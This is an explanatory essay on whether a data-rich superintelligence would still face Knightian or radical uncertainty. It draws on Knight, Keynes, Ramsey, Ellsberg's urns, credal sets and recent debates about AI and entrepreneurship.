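# Whether a data-rich superintelligence would still face Knightian or radical uncertainty

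## What do risk, Knightian uncertainty and radical uncertainty mean?

Risk, Knightian uncertainty and radical uncertainty are terms from economics and decision theory for different ways of not knowing what will happen. People face risk when they have well-grounded probabilities for the possible outcomes, as at a roulette table. They face Knightian uncertainty when nothing warrants a particular probability. The American economist Frank Knight distinguished the two in 1921, the year John Maynard Keynes published his own treatise on probability, and both men thought that much of business life involves uncertainty that cannot be measured. *Radical Uncertainty* (Kay and King, 2020) uses its title as a broader term for uncertainty that neither data nor a known probability distribution can resolve, often because nobody can list the possible outcomes.

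Many economists and statisticians have rejected these distinctions, arguing that a rational person can assign a probability to any event and act on it. The dispute now extends to artificial intelligence with far more data and computing power than any human. Some thinkers expect such a system to act on single, exact probabilities, while others think it would, like people, still face some uncertainty that it couldn't express this way.

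### Credences, evidence and expected value

A credence is a degree of belief in a statement, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). On the orthodox view, credences obey the laws of probability, so the credence in a statement and the credence in its denial add up to 1. A sharp credence is one exact number, such as 0.7. An agent's prior is the set of credences it has before taking account of the evidence in question.

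Bayes' rule gives the orthodox method for changing a credence in the light of evidence. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), the new credence in a statement X, after an agent learns E and nothing else, is

p(X given E) = p(X and E) / p(E).

Suppose a bag holds either 75 red balls and 25 black ones or the reverse, and an agent gives each possibility a prior of 0.5. It draws a red ball. Its prior credence that the bag was mostly red and that it would draw red was 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. Its prior credence that it would draw red from either kind of bag was 0.375 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.5. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.75, its new credence that the bag is mostly red. If it puts the ball back, shakes the bag and draws red again, the same calculation gives 0.9. Bayes' rule specifies how to update a prior but not which prior to start with.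 An agent that gave the mostly red bag a prior of 0.1 would reach only 0.25 and then 0.5 after the same two draws.

Credences guide action through expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a bet pays $100 if the next ball from the bag is red. The agent whose credence in "mostly red" has reached 0.9 puts the probability of another red at 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7, so the bet has an expected value of $70 for that agent, assuming every extra dollar is worth the same as the last. A Bayesian in the full sense holds sharp credences, updates them by Bayes' rule and picks the option with the highest expected value.

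### Chance in the world and ignorance in the reasoner

Equal credences can rest on very different evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts a coin known to be fair, which has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses, with a coin of unknown bias that nobody has tossed. A credence of 0.5 in heads might be reasonable for both. For the fair coin, 0.5 is also the chance of heads, which depends on the coin and how people toss it, so about half of a long run of tosses would land heads. For the untested coin, 0.5 reflects only that the agent has no reason to favour one side, and the actual chance of heads could be 0.2 or 0.9.

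Ignorance can also remain after chance is gone, even in a single toss. Once a fair coin has landed under somebody's hand, no chance remains, because it already shows heads or tails. The people looking at the hand still don't know which, but they could find out by looking under it.

Keynes used the word "weight" for the amount of evidence behind a probability, not which way the evidence points. A Bayesian can represent weight, because credences with more weight move less when new evidence arrives. One head barely shifts the credence about the fair coin, but if an agent spreads its prior evenly over every possible bias of the untested coin, a single head moves its credence from 1/2 to 2/3. This difference gives the Bayesian no reason to prefer a bet on one coin to a bet on the other, because before that toss a bet that pays $100 on heads has an expected value of $50 with either.

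### Ellsberg's urns

Many people do have such a preference. Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) asks readers to imagine two urns, each holding 100 balls. The known urn has 50 red balls and 50 black. The unknown urn has anywhere from 0 to 100 red balls and the rest are black, but the bettor has no information about the mix. Each bet names a colour and pays $100 if the bettor draws a ball of that colour, and nothing otherwise.

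Ellsberg, an American decision theorist, offered people a bet on red and let them choose the urn. Most preferred the known urn, and they still did when he changed the winning colour to black. Within either urn, the same people did not care which colour they bet on.

No single probability fits those choices. Let *r* be the bettor's credence that a ball from the unknown urn is red. If the bettor maximises expected value, preferring the known urn for red means that *r* is less than 0.5, while preferring it for black means that 1 − *r* is less than 0.5, so *r* is greater than 0.5. Neither changing the prize nor supposing that the bettor dislikes risk removes the contradiction, because all four bets pay the same two amounts and only the probabilities can separate them.

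A variant with one urn traces the conflict to a single principle. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Yellow loses under both options in the first choice and wins under both in the second, so it gives no reason to switch from red to black. The statistician Leonard Savage called the idea that such an outcome should not affect the choice the sure-thing principle, and he included it in a set of axioms in 1954. He proved that anyone who obeys the axioms chooses as if maximising expected value with one set of probabilities.

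Ellsberg put hypothetical choices to colleagues, many of them eminent theorists, and gave them time to reconsider, but he did not run a controlled experiment. Paul Samuelson and Gérard Debreu followed Savage's axioms. Howard Raiffa was tempted to violate them and felt guilty about it. Savage himself still violated them when Ellsberg last tested him. A minority went the other way and preferred the unknown urn for both colours, which is equally inconsistent with assigning a single probability to each colour.

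Later laboratory work found the pattern in many subjects, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites experiments in which it was rarer than its fame suggests. The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein have proposed that people carry over a sensible suspicion from ordinary life, where a stranger who offers a bet on an unseen urn may well have rigged it. If so, the choices are consistent with sharp credences plus some misplaced suspicion. Ellsberg himself thought people were responding to the quality of their information, meaning its amount, its reliability and whether its sources agree. He called poor quality of this kind "ambiguity". For an artificial reasoner, the main question is whether avoiding ambiguity is a human error that a better mind would drop or a sound response to thin evidence.

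### Credal sets and the maxmin rule

Those who accept it need a different model of belief, and they usually replace the single probability distribution with a credal set, the set of all distributions that represent the agent's beliefs. The agent then has imprecise credences, which people often summarise as intervals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likens the set to a committee whose members each hold sharp credences and update them by Bayes' rule, while the agent's opinion is that of the whole committee. For the fair coin, every member gives heads a credence of 0.5. For the untested coin, their credences might range from 0 to 1. A standard Bayesian agent corresponds to a committee with one member.

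An agent like this needs a rule for choosing, because a single bet can now have many expected values. The maxmin rule is to choose the option whose lowest expected value over the credal set is highest. Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*, applies it to Ellsberg's problem with a set in which the probability of black from the unknown urn runs from 0.3 to 0.7. If a winning bet pays $100, black from the unknown urn is worth $30 at worst. So is red, because its probability is 0.3 when black's is 0.7. Either colour from the known urn is worth $50 under every distribution in the set. The maxmin agent therefore chooses the known urn both times, without inconsistency.

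The agent's choice depends heavily on how wide its set of probabilities is. If the set includes every probability from 0 to 1, a bet on the unknown urn is worth nothing in the worst case, so the agent would rather bet on an urn with one winning ball in a hundred. Hill reports that this is a common complaint against the rule, but notes that the set can be narrower, because an agent's beliefs may go beyond the information it has. If the agent narrows the set to between 0.4 and 0.6, though, it is hard to tell whether it does so because of a belief about the urn or only because it tolerates more uncertainty.

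An imprecise credence also differs from a sharp credence that the agent has trouble identifying. The philosopher Isaac Levi insisted on this distinction in a passage reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*. He had in mind someone who sees their own state of belief perfectly clearly and judges from the evidence that an exact number would be "unwarranted and arbitrary".

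### Three senses of "irreducible"

People who call some uncertainty irreducible can mean at least three things, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

People who call something uncertain may mean that its outcome is unpredictable. Nobody can predict the next throw of a fair die, but each face has a probability of one sixth, so expected value works well and a casino can build a business on the odds. For the same reason, Keynes (1937) did not count roulette as uncertain in the sense that interested him in *The General Theory of Employment*.

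Keynes was concerned about probabilities that have no justification. His examples included "the price of copper and the rate of interest twenty years hence". We can list the possible interest rates, but it is hard to say why a rate above 6 per cent should have a probability of 0.2 and not 0.1 or 0.35. Keynes held that there was no scientific basis for any such figure. Kay's article *radical uncertainty*, which followed his book with King, makes the same point about COVID-19. Many people had expected a pandemic, but Kay thinks it senseless to ask how probable it was that one would break out in Wuhan in December 2019. A Bayesian can produce a number for either case, but the disagreement is over whether anything justifies choosing that number over nearby ones.

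An unconceived outcome is one that is missing from the agent's list of possibilities. Kay's example is the invention of the wheel, which nobody could have imagined beforehand. Today, no one assigns even a low probability to an invention that nobody has yet imagined, because no one has a name for it. If an agent's credences over its listed outcomes add up to 1, it has left no probability for anything else.

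The older terms match these senses only loosely. Risk covers cases like the roll of a die. Knightian uncertainty is the lack of a warranted probability, whether or not the list of outcomes is complete. Radical uncertainty covers both the interest rate and the invention nobody has imagined. Kay and King contrast it with "resolvable" uncertainty, which we can remove by looking something up or represent with a known probability distribution. A spin of a roulette wheel is therefore resolvable, even though nobody can predict the result. They write about radical uncertainty: "We often do not even know the kinds of things that might happen."

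### What a superintelligence would have more of

A superintelligence here means a reasoner that may have any level of cognitive power but is still bound by physical law. It has to gather observations through instruments, its calculations take time and energy, and it cannot observe the future. A data-rich superintelligence also holds far more observations than any person or institution does now. It is not omniscient, because a being that knew every fact would have no uncertainty.

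Defenders of sharp credences and advocates of credal sets agree that humans lack sharp credences about some things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of sharp credences attribute this to limited computing power and limited insight into our own minds. Advocates of credal sets hold that an agent without these limits could still lack sharp credences, and perhaps should when its evidence is poor. So it matters which advantages a superintelligence has. More data, more computing power, better concepts and greater power to act may each remove one sort of uncertainty while leaving another in place.

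More data can reduce uncertainty about a stable process. In *WARNING*, Lo, a finance economist, and Mueller, a physicist, rank kinds of uncertainty by what could remove them (Lo and Mueller 2010). They compare the easier cases to an honest casino that does not post its odds, which an observer can estimate as closely as desired. In their simulation of a weight on a spring that swings once an hour, one reading a minute for a day, 1,440 in all, gives an excellent estimate of the frequency even though the noise is much stronger than the signal. They compare the harder cases to a casino that may be crooked and changes its rules without notice, where they think even infinite data would not reduce the uncertainty to risk. Like the honest casino's odds, the mix in Ellsberg's unknown urn could be learned from repeated draws, though the next ball would remain unpredictable. Past interest rates help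 predict future ones only to the extent that the forces that set them stay the same.

Computing power removes logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has. Someone who knows the definition of pi but has not calculated its trillionth digit might give each of the ten possible digits a credence of 0.1, and a fast enough computer could find the right one without any new observation. Calculation alone, however, would not reveal the colours in an urn that nobody has sampled.

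Better concepts can add outcomes to the list, or move a phenomenon from one class to another. In Lo and Mueller's example, solar eclipses were mysterious omens 3,000 years ago, but astronomers now predict them with complete certainty. A new concept does not always give an agent grounds for assigning a probability. An agent that had just thought of the wheel would have had no record of wheels from which to judge whether the idea would catch on. It could therefore conceive of an outcome it had previously missed, yet any probability it assigned to that outcome would be unwarranted.

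An agent that can control an outcome may not need to predict it. If it places a die with the six facing up, it does not need to forecast a throw. But it may still be unable to foresee what its choice will lead to. Central banks already face this problem on a small scale, since they set a policy rate and do not need to forecast it, but have to guess what borrowers will do.

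## Why did Knight and Keynes think some uncertainty cannot be measured?

Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, wanted to explain why firms make profits. In the theory of perfect competition, rival firms bid up the cost of labour and materials until it equals the price of the product, which leaves no profit. Knight argued that ignorance of the future gives rise to profit only when nobody can turn it into a known proportion by pooling many cases. A champagne maker cannot tell which bottles will burst, but knows that a nearly constant share will, and adds the loss to the price like any other expense. Fire insurers do the same for house owners, who could not do it alone. If firms knew the probability of every outcome, Knight reasoned, competition would remove profit just as surely as if they could foresee every event.

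### Knight's three kinds of probability judgement

Knight sorted probability judgements by how closely the cases they are based on resemble one another. Throws of a perfect die differ only in accidental ways that favour no face, so anyone can work out without throwing the die that a six has a probability of one sixth. Knight called this *a priori* probability.

Insurers estimate the chance of a house fire by counting fires among similar houses, because they cannot calculate it from first principles. Knight called the result a statistical probability. The houses in a group are never quite alike, so actuaries keep dividing the groups and adjusting the rate for a building's peculiarities.

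Knight's third kind, the estimate, covers cases where there is "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances". His example is a manufacturer who is thinking of enlarging a factory. The manufacturer calculates what they can and forms an opinion about how the venture will turn out, but they can't measure how likely that opinion is to be wrong. The factory has no symmetry to reason from, as the die does, and there are too few similar cases to count, as there are for the house.

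Knight admitted that there is no sharp line between these kinds of probability. Nothing is wholly unique, and a statistician with loose enough standards could always count how many factory extensions had succeeded. But Knight thought hardly any manufacturer would rely on that figure over their own judgement. He also insisted that manufacturers do form probabilities, because they have an opinion about the outcome and another about how far to trust that opinion. The second looks like a probability because it can be expressed as a fraction, but Knight objected that this fraction is not the proportion of successes in any real group of similar cases.

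Knight wrote that when somebody faces a single decision, it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable, because the person treats their own estimate like any other probability. Ellsberg's colleagues did not behave this way. When drawing only once, they preferred the urn whose mix of colours they knew. Knight's theory was about which uncertainties a market can pool, and he did not object to people acting on a numerical estimate.

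### Rival readings of Knight

Economists have disagreed about what Knight meant by uncertainty. For decades, most thought he was distinguishing situations where people can assign probabilities from situations where they cannot. Langlois and Cosgel (1993), in *Frank Knight on Risk, Uncertainty, and the Firm*, explain how this reading made him easy to dismiss. If a probability is only a person's own degree of belief, people can always state one, and no situation counts as uncertain.

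LeRoy and Singell (1987), in *Knight on Risk and Uncertainty*, rejected the usual reading. They argued that Knight shared the modern view that people act as if they have subjective probabilities, and that by uncertainty he meant situations in which insurance markets collapse. These markets can collapse because of moral hazard, where insured people take less care, or adverse selection, where the people most likely to claim are the most eager to buy. The manufacturer fits this account quite well, because someone insured against a failed factory would have less reason to make it succeed and would know more about its prospects than the insurer.

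If LeRoy and Singell are right, Knight's distinction has little to do with the limits of knowledge. A superintelligence could assign precise probabilities to the outcomes of its own venture and still find nobody willing to insure it, because an insurer could not check what the superintelligence knew or control what it did. This problem might be worse when one party to the contract is more intelligent than the other.

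Langlois and Cosgel agree that Knight allowed for subjective probabilities, but they think the uncertainty he described begins with the list of possible outcomes. An insurer and a house owner agree about what it means for a house to burn down. Buyers and sellers of used cars agree about what a bad car is, even if only the sellers know which cars are bad. Someone launching a new kind of business has no such agreed categories, and must judge what could happen before judging how likely it is. On this reading, Knight's uncertainty is close to the problem of unconceived outcomes.

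Knight's text gives some support to Langlois and Cosgel's reading, though less than they suggest. When Knight writes about classifying "instances", he usually means repeated cases, such as throws or buildings, and not the possible results of one case. But one of his conditions for competition without profit is that people know all the alternative possibilities, as well as their probabilities. And when he lists the ways in which people's judgements can differ, he adds a separate factor for "occurrences so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors. So the book contains both the problem of classifying cases and the problem of knowing what results are possible, and a reasoner could solve one without solving the other.

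### How much depends on human limits?

A good deal of Knight's uncertainty comes from human limits. Rakow (2010), in *Risk, uncertainty and prophet*, finds that Knight's description of economic decisions has much in common with Herbert Simon's "bounded rationality", the idea that people choose with limited information and limited powers of calculation. Knight wrote that a finite mind copes with an almost endless variety of things only by sorting them according to a few shared properties. He thought the universe is knowable to a degree so far beyond our powers that we can ignore any lack of order in it. He also listed better prediction among the ways to reduce uncertainty.

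Knight even considered the extreme case in which someone could measure every circumstance exactly. It would seem that they could predict each throw of a die, leaving no probability. He wasn't satisfied with this, and suspected that dice and roulette wheels involve real indeterminacy. Oddly, in his scheme such indeterminacy creates the best probabilities, not unmeasurable uncertainty, because we can trust the figure of one sixth only if nothing favours any face.

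Business outcomes are harder to judge because they depend on both stable causes and accidents, which Knight saw no way to separate. A superintelligence with better instruments and theories could separate them in more cases. Some of Knight's estimates would then become certainties, and others would become known probabilities.

A superintelligence would have more trouble with uniqueness. Suppose it has records of a million factory extensions and describes each by twenty yes-or-no features, such as whether the firm exports and whether interest rates are rising. Twenty features give 2 to the power of 20, or 1,048,576, combinations, so there is on average less than one past case for each. Every further feature that matters doubles the number of combinations without adding any cases. The superintelligence can pool cases that differ, for instance by assuming that exporting helps every industry equally,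 but its probability for the new factory then depends partly on that assumption. It can test the assumption where it has enough data, which is an advantage over a human manufacturer. Any reasoner would still face the difficulty, because it comes from the number of relevant cases in the world.

Knight mentioned another way to form a group, by taking all of one person's judgements, on any subject, and seeing how often that person is right. A machine that makes millions of forecasts could build such a record far faster than a manufacturer who enlarges a factory twice in a lifetime. The record would be a good guide to further questions of the same sort, but a much weaker guide to questions that take twenty years to answer, because few of those would have been answered yet.

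Some of what Knight wrote applies to any learner that is part of the world it is learning about. He observed that learning takes time, during which the situation changes. He also allowed that things might undergo "real change", a phrase he took from the philosopher Henri Bergson, and stop behaving as they used to, so that reasoning from the past would fail. He could set this possibility aside because people run into their own limits much sooner. For a reasoner without those limits, real change might be the main remaining obstacle.

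### Keynes on probabilities without numbers

In his 1921 treatise, Keynes held that a probability is a logical relation between evidence and a conclusion, and that it fixes how strongly someone with that evidence ought to believe the conclusion. He thought some probabilities cannot be measured because evidence can support a belief without supporting it to any exact degree. For example, if a thunderstorm breaks while someone is out for a walk, the probability that they will get home alive falls, but Keynes saw no reason to think that it falls by a definite amount.

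Keynes thought we sometimes cannot say which of two things is more probable. If the barometer is high but the clouds are black, rain may be neither more likely than no rain, nor less likely, nor equally likely. In that case he thought it rational to decide on a whim whether to take an umbrella, and to waste no time debating it.

Keynes explained why some probabilities can't be ranked by comparing probability with similarity. If the standard is a book bound in red goatskin, a blue goatskin book is more like it than a blue calfskin book is, and so is a red calfskin book. But there need not be an answer to whether the blue goatskin or the red calfskin book is closer to the standard, since one has the right leather and the other the right colour. Keynes pictured probabilities as points on several paths that run from impossibility to certainty. We can rank two points on the same path, but often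 not points on different paths. Mathematicians call this a partial ordering.

Credal sets, which came later, give one way to model probabilities that cannot be ranked. Suppose one member of a two-person committee puts the probability of rain at 0.4 and the other puts it at 0.6, and both think a fair coin has a probability of 0.5 of landing heads. The committee as a whole doesn't rank rain as more probable than heads, less probable, or equally probable. Both members think that drawing a red ball from a bag with 51 red balls in 100 is slightly more probable than heads, so if rain and heads were equal, the red ball would also have to be more probable than rain. But the second member thinks rain is more probable than the red ball. The committee can still make some comparisons, since both members must think rain today is at least as probable as rain this afternoon.

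On Keynes's account, computing power alone would not let a superintelligence fill in the missing numbers, because nobody had proposed any method of calculating them, even an impractical one. More data would help, though Keynes held that new evidence gives us a new probability and does not reveal the old one. Statistics on deaths by lightning might put a number on the danger to the walker, but only for someone who has those statistics. A superintelligence would have many more numerical probabilities than we do, but it would still lack them wherever its evidence pointed in different directions and had no common scale.

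Keynes tied rational belief to the reasoning powers people actually have, since otherwise we could never know what our evidence justified. His theory therefore allows that a mind able to grasp logical relations beyond our reach might find a numerical probability where we find none, though he gave no reason to expect this.

The weight of a probability, meaning the amount of evidence behind it, is separate from whether the probability can be measured. Forty years before Ellsberg, Keynes's treatise described a similar pair of urns with black and white balls. Keynes gave white a probability of one half in both and said that only the weight differed, so a probability can have a number even when the evidence behind it is thin. He suspected that weight ought to affect our choices, but he called the question highly perplexing and could find no rule for when to stop collecting evidence. A superintelligence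 would have more evidence on almost everything, and weight would remain a problem for it only where, as Keynes put it, the information available on some option is necessarily small.

### The examples of 1937

In his 1937 article, Keynes turned to economic life and ranked his examples by how uncertain they were. He considered the length of a person's life only slightly uncertain and the weather moderately so. His most uncertain examples were the prospect of a European war, the copper price and the interest rate twenty years on, when a new invention would become obsolete, and the position of private owners of wealth in 1970.

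Keynes gave no separate argument for each example, and they aren't all uncertain for the same reason. War was hard to judge in 1937 partly because data was missing. A reasoner who knew governments' secret plans and weapons stocks could have formed a better-founded credence than a newspaper reader. The outbreak of war in 1939 doesn't show what probability the evidence of 1937 warranted, since a single event is compatible with almost any probability.

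The other examples depend more on events that had not yet happened. An invention becomes obsolete when somebody invents something better, and the fortunes of the wealthy in 1970 depended on laws that nobody had drafted. No one could have observed these events in 1937 with any instrument. They may already have been determined by facts about the world at that time, too numerous for anyone to gather, or they may still have been undetermined. Keynes did not say which. The English economist G. L. S. Shackle later took the second view and based his theory of decision on it.

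Keynes explained how uncertainty affects one of his examples, the interest rate. People have to act, so they assume that the present will continue, take existing prices to reflect a correct view of the future, and copy the majority. Because these conventions rest on so little, he thought, confidence can collapse without warning. People then want to hold money, which earns nothing, because they distrust their own forecasts, and the interest rate is the price of getting them to part with it.

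So forecasting the rate of interest partly means forecasting other people's confidence in their forecasts. A superintelligence might be much better than we are at modelling a nervous crowd, but its knowledge would not remove the crowd's ignorance, and that ignorance makes the rate jump. Kay and King rely on a similar point when they argue that economies have no fixed laws to learn.

### Ramsey's reply

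The most influential objection to Keynes came from Frank Ramsey, who reviewed the treatise in 1922. *Ramsey and Keynes revisited* (Gerrard, 2023) follows the dispute from there. Ramsey first suggested that all probabilities might be numerical, and that we fail to find some of the numbers because our logical insight is imperfect. If so, a mind with perfect insight would find them all. By 1926 he denied that Keynes's logical relations exist. He now held that a belief is a disposition to act, and that we can measure its strength by what a person would do. For example, he wrote that whenever we go to the station, we are betting that the train will run.

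In a simplified version of Ramsey's method, a person looks at a ticket that pays $100 if it rains tomorrow and names the price at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell it. If the price is $40, their credence in rain is 0.4. Ramsey himself used a scale of value other than money, since an extra dollar may matter less to the rich. He also argued that someone whose prices break the laws of probability can be offered a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Savage's axioms developed from this approach.

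A follower of Keynes can answer that people often name prices that do not measure their beliefs. Keynes had already discussed the insurers at Lloyd's of London, who would price nearly any risk. In August 1912 they were quoting 60 per cent to insure against Woodrow Wilson's election as US president, 30 per cent against William Taft's and 20 per cent against Theodore Roosevelt's. These rates add up to 110 per cent, so a broker who sold equal amounts of all three policies was sure of a profit, whatever he thought of the candidates. A policy's rate also rose when many customers wanted it, although the candidate's chances had not changed. This answer only partly succeeds, because Ramsey asks for a price at which someone would take either side of the bet, and an insurer's quotation includes a margin that makes one side better.

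A stronger answer is that such a price may not exist. Somebody who knows little about tomorrow's weather might pay up to $30 for the ticket, refuse to sell it for less than $70, and neither buy nor sell at prices in between. Ramsey's method assumes that the highest buying price and the lowest selling price are the same. If we force the person to name one figure, they will, but they might easily have named another, and their evidence would give them no reason to think they had made a mistake. The interval from 0.3 to 0.7 therefore describes their belief more accurately than the figure they were forced to name.

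Keynes also accepted most of what the betting method can show. In 1937 he wrote that the need to act compels us to behave exactly as if we had multiplied each prospect by its probability. He and Ramsey could therefore agree about how people behave, but they disagreed about whether the evidence justifies the probabilities an observer could infer from that behaviour. In 1929 Ramsey himself criticised his earlier paper for treating partial belief as something for a psychologist to define and measure.

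Scholars still dispute how much Keynes conceded to Ramsey. In 1922 he told the philosopher C. D. Broad that Ramsey and other young critics could damage his theory, but that he was confident they were wrong. After Ramsey's death in 1930 he wrote, "So far I yield to Ramsey – I think he is right." Gerrard sets out the rival interpretations. Bradley Bateman thinks Keynes accepted subjective probability. Rod O'Donnell thinks he conceded only that Ramsey's results follow from Ramsey's axioms. Jochen Runde and John Davis think he stopped treating probabilities as logical relations but still held that some have no numerical value. That last position is consistent, whatever Keynes intended, because someone can believe that probabilities are people's degrees of belief rather than logical relations and still deny that every one of them is an exact number.

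Ramsey's method applies to anything that acts, so it would work on a superintelligence too. Engineers could build one that always had a single price for every bet, and an observer could then recover a sharp credence from its choices. They could also build a second one with the same evidence but a different prior, and it might price a bet on the interest rate in twenty years quite differently. Ramsey's method would measure both credences correctly, but it would not give either machine a reason to adopt the other's.

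## Can AI make the economic future calculable?

Ramsey's method requires someone willing to bet. Kay and King object that sensible people refuse to bet on most things, and they distrust the numbers people give when pressed. Their best-known example is the hunt for Osama bin Laden. In the spring of 2011 Barack Obama asked his CIA advisers whether bin Laden was living in a particular compound in Pakistan. One was 95 per cent certain, others said 80 per cent, and some went as low as 40 or 30. Obama later complained of "probabilities that disguised uncertainty". Kay and King think the right starting point was to ask, "What is going on here?"

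### Small worlds and large worlds

In *Ergodicity*, Kay explains this position using a distinction Savage drew when he set out his axioms. In a small world, a person can list in advance every option, every way things might turn out and the result of each combination, then choose one permanent plan. Savage thought it ridiculous to attempt this for a whole life, and humanly impossible even for a picnic or a game of chess.

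The rules of chess define every possible game. The only difficulty is that there are too many games for people to work through, so more computing power helps. Nobody has written down everything that might happen at a picnic, so a machine that could search every game of chess would still have to judge which possibilities a picnic includes.

Kay links small worlds to puzzles. A puzzle comes with a complete description and one solution, which every competent person accepts once it is found. Large worlds contain mysteries, a term he takes from the former US intelligence official Greg Treverton. In a mystery the options may be unclear, and even hindsight may not show which decision was right. For example, the raid on bin Laden's compound succeeded, but Obama may have been lucky.

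According to Kay, radical uncertainty usually comes from vague questions, outcomes that nobody can list, and processes that change. American mortgage lenders' trust in past default records led them to lend to people unlike the borrowers in those records. A forecast can also change what it forecasts. Kay argues that if people had expected Lehman Brothers to collapse in September 2008, they would have acted differently and it would not have collapsed as it did.

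Kay and King recommend reasoning by narrative. A decision maker forms a "reference narrative", a realistic story of how a plan will go, then looks for events that could derail it and makes the plan robust against them. For example, a bank can hold more capital so that it can survive a crisis without knowing when it will come.

Kay writes that computers beat people in small worlds because they make no calculation errors, but that they can solve large-world problems only by finding small-world problems that resemble them, and the resemblance may be misleading. The investment newsletter Equity Mates (2021) reported Kay and King's argument that human minds will always be better suited than computers to radical uncertainty. In a later talk, *Embracing Uncertainty*, King uses AI as an example of a technology that people can imagine in general terms but whose path they cannot predict.

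The theory does not fully support the claim about human minds. Vague questions, unlisted outcomes and changing processes are as much a problem for people as for machines. If these make the future incalculable for machines, they make it incalculable for people too, and people can cope better only because of some skill that machines happen to lack.

### Bayesian objections

In *The madness of Mervyn King's uncertainty*, the science writer Chivers (2020) agrees with Kay and King that people trust their models too much. During the credit crunch, the finance chief of Goldman Sachs said the bank was seeing 25-standard-deviation moves several days in a row. On the usual bell curve, even a 7-standard-deviation day should come about once in three billion years, so the model was wrong. But Chivers would keep using models, with wider margins and some room for the unforeseen.

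Chivers points to the psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, whose forecasters assign probabilities to political events and check them against results. For Bolivia's 2020 presidential election, they gave four candidates 27, 31, 16 and 23 per cent, and left 3 per cent for any other outcome. Kay and King say the sensible answer to whether there will be another global financial crisis within ten years is "I don't know". Chivers counts about two such crises in the past century, which suggests starting from a probability of 20 per cent and adjusting for current conditions.

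That figure is better than nothing, since it gives a reason not to treat a crisis as either certain or negligible. But it rests on a count of two crises, which raises Knight's problem of classifying cases. Chivers himself says that the count depends on the definition of a crisis, and someone with a slightly broader definition might count four and start from 40 per cent.

Kay replies that Tetlock gets precise answers by setting aside the vaguer questions that decision makers face, such as whether to send in the troops. This is only a partial answer, because that decision depended partly on a precise question, whether bin Laden was in the house. If the raid was worth ordering at any probability above 0.25, all four advisers' estimates would favour it, and Obama would not need to choose among them. If the threshold was 0.5, two estimates would favour the raid and two would oppose it. Averaging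 the four gives about 0.61, which supports the raid but hides the disagreement that a credal set containing all four would preserve.

*Reading 'Radical Uncertainty'* (2026), a blog review by the data scientist datascienceconfidential, makes a more technical objection. Kay and King call some probability calculations meaningless, as if the calculations had missed a true probability. The review argues that a probability always belongs to a model, which reflects what its maker does not know, so two people who are ignorant of different things can properly give different probabilities. This defends the calculations but gives no reason to prefer one model to another, and Keynes thought such a reason was missing.

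The same review accepts that we often cannot list the possible outcomes, and uses a toy example to test whether a narrative might then work better. Four states have true probabilities of 1/30, 2/30, 27/30 and 0, but only the first two occurred before conditions changed. One forecaster extrapolates from the past and gives those two states probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. Another gives 1/2 to the more likely of the two, as a reference narrative, and 1/2 to the fourth state, as an allowance for the unknown. Each forecast scores 1 minus the sum of the squared gaps between its probabilities and the true ones. The narrative forecast scores slightly higher, at −0.25 against −0.26.

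That win came from the allowance for the unknown, not from the narrative. A third forecaster could also put half the probability on the fourth state but split the other half in proportion to past frequencies, as 1/6 and 1/3. That forecast scores −0.15, better than either of the others. The example therefore favours Chivers's advice to keep the numbers and leave room for surprise, but it provides no rule for how much room to leave.

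*The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), a reply by a probability modeller, treats the book as advice about when to build a model. It presents William Perry, a former US defence secretary with a doctorate in mathematics, as an example to follow. Perry said he never had the time or data to build a model at the Pentagon, but that his training made him think about problems differently.

### Four obstacles for an AI entrepreneur

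Townsend, Hunt and colleagues (2025), who study entrepreneurship, accept in *Are the Futures Computable?* that AI helps new firms gather information and make predictions. But they argue that AI's value still depends on how well it handles four linked problems that make up Knightian uncertainty: actor ignorance, practical indeterminism, agentic novelty and competitive recursion. They conclude that AI is limited wherever the problems involve computational irreducibility, meaning that no method finds the result much faster than letting the process run.

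AI can help most with actor ignorance, meaning what the entrepreneur doesn't know, because much of the missing information about patents, suppliers or customers is recorded somewhere. Practical indeterminism arises when the future depends on too many interacting events for anyone to trace. An AI can't predict which path events will take, but it can simulate many paths and count how often each outcome occurs. Irreducibility doesn't prevent this, though the counts are only as reliable as the simulator.

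Agentic novelty comes from people who invent things and adopt new aims, and no simulator includes a product that nobody has thought of. AI lets firms invent faster, which may make the future harder for everyone else to predict.

Competitive recursion arises because each firm's best move depends on its rivals' moves, which depend on its own. Suppose a market has room for one new firm. A firm that enters alone gains $30 million, two firms that enter together lose $10 million each, and a firm that stays out gets nothing. If either firm enters and the other stays out, neither would gain by changing its decision. The same is true if each enters with a probability of 0.75, because the expected gain from entering is then 0.25 × 30 − 0.75 × 10 = 0, the same as staying out. Two superintelligences that knew all these figures could not deduce from them which of the three patterns the other would follow.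 They might find out by talking or by studying each other's past behaviour, but more computing power would not help.

Townsend and colleagues, in an article first published in December 2023, used Knightian uncertainty to mark the limits of AI. Ramoglou, Schaefer and colleagues (2024) soon replied in *Artificial intelligence forces us to rethink Knightian uncertainty*, arguing that the concept itself needs rethinking.

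How far AI requires rethinking Knightian uncertainty depends on what the concept covers. *Chance, probability, and uncertainty at the edge of human reasoning* (Townsend, Hunt and Rady, 2024) reads Knight as combining real indeterminism in events with people's partial knowledge and their subjective beliefs. AI plainly reduces the gaps in people's knowledge. It may also make beliefs more alike, if thousands of founders consult the same model. It does not change indeterminism, if it exists, and AI agents add new actors whose choices others must guess. A definition of Knightian uncertainty based on what human founders know would therefore need revising with each new generation of AI, unlike one based on indeterminism.

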